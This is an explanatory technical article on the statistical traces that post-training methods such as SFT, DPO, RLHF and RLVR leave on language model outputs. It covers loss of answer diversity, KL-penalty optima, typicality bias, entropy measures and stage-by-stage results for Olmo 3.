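# Statistical fingerprints that post-training leaves on language model outputs

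## How post-training works and what counts as a fingerprint

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that estimate which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train these models in two phases. During pretraining, the network processes trillions of words from web pages, books and code, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next word well. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It is meant to make the model follow instructions, please the people who rate its answers and solve problems.

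Post-training also changes the statistics of the text, mostly in ways no developer intended. Answers to the same prompt vary less, lists of supposedly random numbers contain too few repeats, and certain words and names recur. The confidence a model expresses also matches its accuracy less closely. Researchers can measure these traces from the output alone, and they treat them as fingerprints of the training.

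### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network uses the tokens so far to score every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. Training therefore shapes a probability distribution over possible replies, and each reply is one sample from it. One odd reply reveals very little about the distribution, so studies in this field sample thousands.

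The person running the model can reshape the distribution during sampling. The usual control is temperature, a number T by which the software divides the scores before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 each probability is squared and rescaled, giving about 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and above 1 the distribution flattens. A second control, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a share p.

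Sampling settings can have a larger effect than the difference a researcher wants to measure. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often models write "wait" while solving maths problems, a word that reasoning models often use before they reconsider a step. After a long run of reinforcement learning, a version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, produced "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. The base model stayed near 5 at both settings. So a comparison between two models is only meaningful if both ran at the same settings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, for example, sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, even though the developers of the base model recommend a temperature of 1.0.

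### The stages of training

The first stage produces the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and then on 100 billion tokens of selected material in "midtraining." Both phases use next-token prediction, but the developers added instruction data and worked reasoning traces to the midtraining material to prepare the model for post-training. A base model of this kind has therefore already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

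Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The data are prompts with example answers, and the signal is still next-token prediction, except that usually only the tokens of the answer count. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, give the quantity that SFT minimises for a question q and an answer y₁ … y_N:

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, q)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the question and the answer so far. The loss is small when the model assigns the example answer a high probability, so SFT moves the model towards the style of the examples. That style is often another model's. Ettinger's team assembled about 2.3 million examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, with answers largely from two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it can pass habits directly from one model to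 the next.

After SFT, developers usually train the model on preferences. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will pick, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model from the start of this stage.

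Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It works straight from triples of a question q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and it minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|q) / π_ref(y⁺|q)] − β log [π(y⁻|q) / π_ref(y⁻|q)] )

where π_ref is the reference model, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. Each ratio compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was before. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one by this measure. Nothing in the formula requires the preferred answer itself to become more likely, only the gap between the two to widen.

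The preferences used to train recent open models may not come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Any difference between the two models' prose becomes part of the training signal, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

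The last stage in many current recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. The training data are problems with checkable solutions, such as a sum with a known result or an instruction to "write exactly three paragraphs". The model generates answers, a program checks them, and each correct answer earns a fixed reward. In GRPO, a widely used variant, the model produces a group of answers to each problem, and the algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them. RLVR provides no examples to imitate, and its rewards don't directly target wording. In practice, this stage can also include tasks without checkable solutions, such as the open-ended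 chat in Olmo 3, where a language model judges the answers.

### What counts as a fingerprint

A statistical fingerprint is a measurable, repeatable difference between a model's output distribution and a stated baseline. In computer security, "fingerprint" can also mean something a developer plants.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) is an example of planting. Its method trains a model to answer ten secret keys, strings that mix classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The training set has at most 60 examples, and for a model with 13 billion parameters the procedure takes under a minute on one processor. If someone later fine-tunes the model and passes it off as their own work, the publisher can test whether it descends from the original by typing in a key and checking for that word. A watermark, by contrast,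 marks the model's output. The developer typically makes the model more likely to pick tokens that a secret rule selects, so that a detector can tell whether a text came from a machine, or whether a rival trained a model on it.

Post-training leaves fingerprints unintentionally, so anyone can look for them without a key, even in models whose developers are unwilling to help. However, these fingerprints are not guaranteed to be unique to one model or to survive the next update. The distinction between accidental and deliberate fingerprints becomes less clear once developers notice a habit and start to adjust it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company changed how often ChatGPT uses the em dash (*The Last Fingerprint*, 2026).

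### Three baselines

Researchers look for fingerprints by comparing a model's output with the output of its base version, text written by people, or the output of other models. The comparison with the base version is used to find what post-training changed. Human text is the right baseline for judging whether a model writes like a person, though people differ among themselves. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for this by dividing the gap between model and human text by the standard error of the gap between two consecutive passages of human writing. Other models are the baseline for telling models apart, and the absence of a feature can be as distinctive as its excess. *The Last Fingerprint* measured 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and none from Meta's Llama models.

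The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. The counts of "wait" that Kou and colleagues made on a set of 500 competition maths problems are a good illustration:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, base version | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.94 | 4.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 3.93 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 0 | under 0.01 |

The finished Olmo model has the highest rate of "wait" in the right-hand column, hundreds of times that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Olmo overuses the word compared with other models, but its rate is slightly lower than that of its own base version. Qwen3 produces "wait" less often than Olmo but, unlike Olmo, developed the habit after the base model stage.

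Comparing a model with its base version can also lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with human text. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often five families of open models used a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y". Its frequency rose from the base model to SFT in all five families, and rose again with DPO in the two that had a DPO version, though one of the rises (OLMo 2 at SFT) becomes a fall if truncated answers are excluded. Even so, ten of the twelve models used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 times in human text. The exact size of that gap is unreliable because the human figure rests on 38 occurrences and the search of human text accepted more variants of the phrase. Five commercial models, by contrast, used the phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people.

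The two baselines, the base model and human writing, often agree. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 complete almost 10,000 medical abstracts. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it also used 813 of those words more than the human authors had. This is reassuring for scientific English and one small model, but it doesn't show that one baseline can replace the other elsewhere.

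### Which stage caused the change?

Comparing a base model with its finished version can show that post-training made a difference, but not which part of it did. Qwen3 8B went from no uses of "wait" to 3.93 per 1,000 tokens after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Juzek and Ward suspected that learning from preferences caused word overuse, but the two Llama versions they compared also differ in instruction tuning, training for tool use and safety measures. They made the reasonable assumption that these other differences were not the cause, since none is known to cause word overuse, and then ran a separate experiment with human raters to support it.

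Some developers make the problem easier by publishing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. Lambert's team did so for Tülu 3, releasing the models after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR at three sizes, along with the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a release that adds the full pretraining data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 branches from one base model into a reasoning line (Think), a conversational line (Instruct) and a set of models that skip SFT and DPO (RL-Zero). A researcher can give the same prompts to each checkpoint and see where a statistic jumps.

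Olmo 3 started using "wait" often before post-training began, even though the habit looks like a result of post-training. Kou and colleagues found 0.04 occurrences per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 after midtraining, which included reasoning traces. The rate was 3.86 after SFT and DPO, and 4.52 after the last round of reinforcement learning.

More such families now exist. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5. In Apertus, reinforcement learning comes before DPO, which helps separate the effect of a stage from the effect of its position in the training order. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled 21 checkpoints, three per family. Identifying the right base model also takes care. InternLM2's developers released two candidate base models, and the fine-tuned version was trained from only one of them.

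A jump between two checkpoints could come from the training method or the data, since every stage combines the two. The Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3 go through the same methods in the same order with different data, and Karouzos and colleagues found that they lose most of their variety at different stages. It is therefore too simple to attribute an effect to SFT or DPO alone. The two lines are not fully separate, however, because the Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint.

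Each stage also builds on the changes made by earlier ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Retraining of this kind is the stronger test because the experimenter decides what changes. Kou and colleagues also did some retraining, running their own version of GRPO for 400 steps on the Olmo 3 base model, which already writes "wait". The model ended up using the word at 0.81 times its original rate, compared with 1.58 times after the developers' own reinforcement learning run from the same base model.

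## Why post-training concentrates probability

Post-training reduces variety when it moves probability from many possible answers onto a few. Part of this shift follows from the training objective and would happen even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. The rest comes from the data and from imperfect training. Working out what distribution a training stage would produce if it succeeded completely helps separate the two causes.

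### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single question in RLHF, let r(y) be the reward for an answer y, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, π(y) its probability under the model in training, and b the weight of the KL penalty. The procedure tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

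To find the maximum, start with a candidate:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / b) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = b log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + b log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and what remains is

b log Z − b Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is −b times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero only when π equals π*, so the whole expression is largest there. The trained probability at the optimum is therefore proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/b).

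Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / b)

Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, and the β in its loss corresponds to b.

Most papers write β for b, but some, including *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), write β for 1/b, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. All values below are values of b.

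### How a small preference grows

Reward models in RLHF usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first. Suppose raters choose one answer 52.4% of the time and the other 47.6%, a split that comes from an experiment on word choice covered in a later section. The reward gap is log(52.4 / 47.6), or about 0.096. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the optimum looks like this:

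| Penalty weight b | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of the less preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 47.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 13% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 0.007% |

At b = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split exactly. At lower values it exaggerates the majority's preference, and by b = 0.01 an almost even split becomes nearly unanimous. These numbers illustrate the formula and do not estimate any real model. The effect depends only on the ratio r/b, so the same b has a stronger effect when the reward model's scores are further apart. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum.

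### Raters' taste for typical text

The example treats the reward as unrelated to the reference model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the two are linked because people tend to prefer familiar and predictable text. They draw on psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and more readily believe statements that are easy to process. A base model's probabilities offer a rough measure of how typical a text is, so they write the reward as

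r(y) = r_true(y) + a log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term. Here r_true is how good the answer really is and a is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this into the optimum turns the bias term into an extra power of the reference probability:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(r_true(y) / b)

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a is twice b, so the power is 3, and three equally good answers have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Cubing and rescaling these gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.93 bits. The effect resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/3, except that it applies to whole answers instead of one token at a time, and the person running the model can't simply switch it off.

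This could matter most for requests with many acceptable answers. In the paper's example, a model gets five requests for a joke about coffee and responds each time with the same one, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged.

To look for the bias in real data, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. The answer with the higher likelihood per token under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

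This is good evidence that the bias exists in that dataset, but much weaker evidence of how strongly the bias sharpens a trained model. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the estimate uses the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 100 in the total, so putting 0.57 into 1 + a/b would greatly overstate the effect on long answers. Likelier text may also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct alternative, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it.

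Typicality bias also arises only when raters, or models that imitate them, judge the outputs. When a program checks the answers instead, as in RLVR, any narrowing of the outputs must have another cause.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual settings make a narrow distribution the optimum, so training loses diversity even when it reaches that optimum. They call a distribution diverse if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they use the odds formula to check when the optimum is diverse.

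When two answers start out equally likely but receive different rewards, the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the reward gap. At b = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Unless the top answers have almost exactly equal rewards, one of them ends up with nearly all the probability.

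When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds are the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of b. Such ties are normal in RLVR. If a standard solution was 15 times as likely as an unusual one before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, even with a weaker penalty.

When both the reward and the starting probability differ, b decides which answer wins. The two are equally likely at the optimum when

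r(y₂) − r(y₁) = b [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

In one of the paper's simulations, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while a less familiar one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the preference should switch at b = 0.25 / 1.9, or about 0.13. As predicted, the simulated model favoured the familiar answer at b = 0.15 and the less familiar one at b = 0.10.

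Many researchers had blamed this concentration on the direction of the KL penalty. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers and was thought to settle on one peak of a distribution. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and was thought to cover every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting simple curves that can't match a distribution with several peaks. A flexible model can match one under either version, and forward KL, like reverse KL, leaves equally rewarded answers in their reference proportions. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice matters in practice and present a better-chosen divergence as a way to make reasoning models more diverse. The two positions may be compatible, since a penalty can change the path of training even if it doesn't determine the shape of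 the ideal result.

GX-Chen's team also tested a remedy that follows from the mathematics. For each answer whose reward passes a threshold, they take a good reference answer z and replace the reward by

r(z) + b [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The correction cancels the reference probability at the optimum, which makes all the good answers equally likely. In experiments with language models and molecule-generating models, it improved diversity without lowering quality. These results support the view that the choice of target matters, but they don't show how much it contributes to the narrowing in ordinary chat assistants.

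With tied rewards, the optimum counts as "collapse" by the paper's standard because the reference model already favoured some correct answers over others. Training removes the wrong answers but leaves the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. Comparing the reference model with a perfectly trained one would therefore show no narrowing among the correct answers.

### Does the penalty protect variety?

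In an earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula more optimistically. Without the KL penalty, if one answer has the highest reward, the optimal model gives it a probability of 1, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Adding the penalty turns the problem into a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior and exp(r/b) is the evidence. They credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, similarly use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to guard against mode collapse.

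The optimistic reading is correct that any answer possible under the reference model remains possible at the optimum, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. But an answer's probability can still be 10⁻⁴³, so small that nobody will ever draw it. As the penalty coefficient b shrinks towards zero, the Bayesian update approaches the collapse that Korbak's team set out to avoid. So the disagreement is mostly about the size of b relative to the reward gaps, rather than the existence of a penalty.

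The value of b in a configuration file may not be a good guide either, because common training software doesn't aim exactly at the distribution the formula describes. No one can sum over every possible answer, so the software estimates the KL penalty from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four common ways to do this when the samples come from the current model. Only one gave an unbiased gradient, meaning that its updates push in the right direction on average. The version that GRPO popularised trained stably but had a biased gradient. Another had an average gradient of zero, so on average it applied no penalty, whatever the value of b.

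### Why tied answers can still narrow

Since the optimum preserves the proportions among tied answers, something else must cause any narrowing among them. In preference training, one possible cause is typicality bias, which breaks ties that would otherwise exist. Two other explanations concern the training process and would also apply to RLVR.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that maximises the average reward with no KL term. They assume that each outcome has its own adjustable score, which a softmax turns into a probability, and that training moves smoothly uphill. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

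d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct outcomes have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and the remaining 0.6 is on wrong ones. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct outcomes have an advantage of 0.6. But the first gets an update of 0.18 and the second only 0.06, because the model produces the first more often and so reinforces it more often. The leader pulls away even though the reward is equal.

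In a test on a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group of samples restored all four. The theorem omits the KL penalty, which pulls the model's probabilities back towards the reference model's. The drift between equally rewarded answers also slows once wrong answers become rare, because the advantage of a correct answer then approaches zero. How far a real model drifts depends on these effects and on when developers stop training.

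Chance alone can also concentrate probability. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal update preserves the proportions among equally rewarded answers, but real updates are noisy because they use a limited number of samples. If two answers start at 50% each and an update randomly moves them to either 60/40 or 40/60, their average probabilities stay the same, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 in both cases. The next update draws its samples from the shifted distribution, so the reductions in entropy tend to build up.

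To isolate this effect, Huang's team studied a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with the same reward for every answer. They proved that expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function along each possible update. An individual step can still raise entropy if it updates on a rare answer. The prediction holds even when every answer gets a reward of −1, although penalising common answers most often might be expected to spread the distribution out. In that case the theory predicts rare but large drops in entropy, which the team observed.

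### Supervised fine-tuning narrows without a reward

SFT also has a target distribution, even though it uses no reward or raters. Huang and colleagues give the standard result that the average SFT loss equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution, plus a constant that depends only on the data. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability it has in the training examples. If 90% of the examples begin with the same phrase, a model that minimizes the loss will begin 90% of its answers with that phrase, however varied the base model was.

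Instruction datasets often contain a single answer per prompt. A model that fit this data perfectly would give that answer a probability of 1. In practice, the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it also learns what the answers have in common and applies this to new prompts.

SFT does not inherently narrow a model's outputs, however. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probability that two independent answers from a model to the same prompt match, and divided it by the same probability for the people the model was meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough training data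 all four came close to 1.

They repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the programs' structures were instead of counting exact matches. The models started both above and below the human level, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1. So training on varied human answers can make a model's outputs more varied. Too little data can still distort the result in either direction, depending on the model and the dataset.

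The SFT model usually serves as the reference for preference training, so any narrowing from SFT is already part of π_ref. A KL penalty then keeps the model close to this narrower distribution and does not pull it back towards the base model.

### A controlled test of one-sided training

Dierking and colleagues tested what happens when post-training pushes a model towards one side of a question about values. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They set aside 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

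They trained one copy of a model towards each end of six dimensions, for twelve runs per setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. Because they trained in both directions on every dimension, the untrained model's average agreement with the trained side is 50%.

SFT produced the narrowing quickly, with all three models choosing the trained side on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Llama ended at 100%, and at 99% on questions about work and family, topics it had never seen in training. The change also appeared in free writing, though less completely. A language model scored the answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, and the final Llama models averaged 6.09.

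The RLHF runs varied the KL penalty. With preference labels that always favoured the trained side, Llama chose that side on the following share of test questions:

| Penalty weight b | Share of answers on the trained side |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.005 | 96% |
| 0.002 | 86% |
| 0.001 | 92% |

The overall pattern fits the formula. With a strong penalty, the model mostly stayed on whichever side the untrained model had favoured, even when training rewarded the other. With a weaker penalty, it favoured the rewarded side. The rise isn't perfectly smooth, but each configuration was run only once, so the dip at 0.002 may be chance. Comparing the probabilities of the two answer letters is also an imperfect measure, because after RLHF the models put on average less than half of their probability on those letters. The free-text scores,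 which avoid this problem, also rose as the penalty weakened, from 4.42 at b = 0.2 to 6.16 at b = 0.001.

The team then added disagreement by reversing the preference on 25% or 45% of the training questions. At b = 0.001, the 75/25 data led to 93% agreement with the majority side, about the same as unanimous data, because the reward model had learned to score the majority's side higher on almost every question. The minority preferences were therefore mostly lost before the language model's own training began. The 55/45 data led to 70% agreement. The reward models trained on it gave the two sides almost equal scores and often favoured the minority's side, so the language model had no consistent preference to amplify.

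DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini almost entirely to the trained side at every penalty setting from b = 2 to b = 0.05. The penalty did affect how well the model could still take the other side on request. A question counted as steerable if the model chose whichever side it was told to. With DPO, the share of steerable questions stayed above 80% at b = 2 but fell below 25% at b = 0.05. With SFT on Llama, it dropped from 88% to 0.9%.

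That last figure overstates the loss. When Llama was told to take the untrained side and write its own answer, it still leaned that way, averaging 5.12 out of 7, compared with 6.28 before training. In the RLHF runs, free-text steering got worse with longer training, but not with a weaker penalty. The models with the weakest penalty ended up easier to steer than some with a much stronger one.

Brief training also restored much of the lost ability. The team trained the final SFT versions of Llama to identify which answer matched a described point of view, without asking them to adopt it. Steerability on the multiple-choice questions rose to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side on 90% of questions when given no instruction. Some of the recovery may be practice on a closely related task, because the identification and steering prompts had similar wording. Even so, a model can keep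 a very concentrated default and still produce the alternatives when a prompt asks for them.

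## Loss of variety and entropy

Post-trained models usually give more similar answers to a repeated prompt than their base versions do. How much variety they lose depends on whether a study measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, the wording of its answers, or their content. A model can lose variety by one of these measures and gain it by another.

### What the measures count

Token entropy describes a single step of generation. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy in bits is

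H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% have an entropy of 1.3 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 2.5, so the uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

The branching factor extends this idea to a whole reply. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, take the total entropy of the reply, divide it by the number of tokens N and convert the result back into a number of choices:

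B = 2^(H_total / N)

A small branching factor still allows many different texts. With B = 2, a 100-token reply has about 10³⁰ effective versions, and with B = 1.2 it has about 83 million.

Computing the total entropy of a model's replies (H_total) exactly would require summing over every possible reply, so the team estimated it from 50 sampled replies per prompt. For short replies, they calculated the entropy at every step. For long ones, they used the average of −log p over the sampled tokens, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer. The estimates tend to be too low because a limited sample misses rare continuations. They also depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing a base model with its own post-trained version is safer than comparing model families.

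Karouzos and colleagues measure lexical variety in finished texts. They count the different n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, in a set of answers, divide by the number they would expect if the same quantity of tokens were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and average the results for n from 1 to 5. The division is meant to keep answer length alone from changing the score.

Semantic variety concerns content. A separate neural network converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For K answers to one prompt, the mean distance is

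D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. With 16 answers there are 120 pairs. A value of 0 means that the embeddings are identical.

The effective number of distinct answers is a more intuitive measure of variety. For multiple-choice answers, Skobelev and colleagues use 1 / Σ p², the inverse of the probability that two independent answers match. Probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% give 2.7 effective answers. Free text rarely matches exactly, so Karouzos's team used the Vendi Score, which is based on the similarities between answers. To compute it, they divide the table of similarities by the number of answers, K, and exponentiate the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. With 16 answers, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are completely dissimilar.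 The score uses the same embeddings as the mean distance, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

These measures can diverge widely. Suppose a model begins with a token that selects one of four equally likely plots, then writes the other 99 tokens with complete certainty. Its total entropy is 2 bits and its branching factor is 1.01, yet it produces four different stories. Another model always tells the same plot but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 50 of its 100 positions. Its total entropy is 50 bits and its branching factor is 1.41, although all its stories mean the same thing. In real outputs, Yang's team found that the correlation between the branching factor and the number of distinct n-grams was positive, negative or absent depending on the model and task.

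### Entropy during a training run

Researchers also use "entropy" for a measure they monitor during reinforcement learning, which is the model's token entropy averaged over its current attempts at the training problems. When this average falls, the attempts contain fewer uncertain steps, which matters because the algorithm learns by comparing different attempts. Finished answers to other prompts haven't necessarily become alike, because a model can become certain about almost every token and still choose among several approaches, as in the example with four plots.

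The two measurements can also cover different text. The training average usually includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only the answers. They found that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think slightly increased semantic variety on average, from 34% to 38% of the base model's level, but reduced lexical variety on nearly all tasks. Reinforcement learning can therefore make wording more uniform without making content more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues didn't report token entropy during the run, so the result doesn't show whether entropy and semantic variety moved in opposite directions.

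### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the earlier systematic comparisons. They sampled sets of answers and measured n-gram variety, overlap in wording and embedding similarity. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the study found that RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. But it found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following.

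Karouzos's team tracked the loss through the stages of post-training. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times.

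The table gives the change in mean semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value and averaged over the tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

SFT on the Instruct data started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The additional training raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, so the 38% loss in the Instruct row is what remained after this partial recovery. Retraining a narrowed model on other data can therefore restore some of its variety, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the base model would have lost if it had been trained directly on the Instruct data.

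The recovery also varied between tasks. The median task regained 40% of the variety that Think-SFT had lost. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, regained almost 90%, while HumanEval, a set of programming problems, regained almost nothing. Two tasks lost even more variety.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in Think to its narrow SFT data, whose answers came from two related models. The Instruct data drew on more sources, including several versions of GPT. This is plausible, but the Instruct data also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of function calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teacher models.

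The DPO column has a similar problem. Think may have lost little variety during DPO because it had little left, and the two lines also used different preference pairs. The Instruct average of −23% combines results that differ widely between benchmarks. DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will do, but only 2% on WildBench, a collection of real user requests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO increased variety by 21 percentage points and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37.

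RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning is harmless, because most of these models also improved very little. On GSM8K they solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Another language model judged their stories better than the base model's about as often as worse. One programming variant, however, improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval. Its answers overall were as varied as the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike, with a mean distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12 for the base model.

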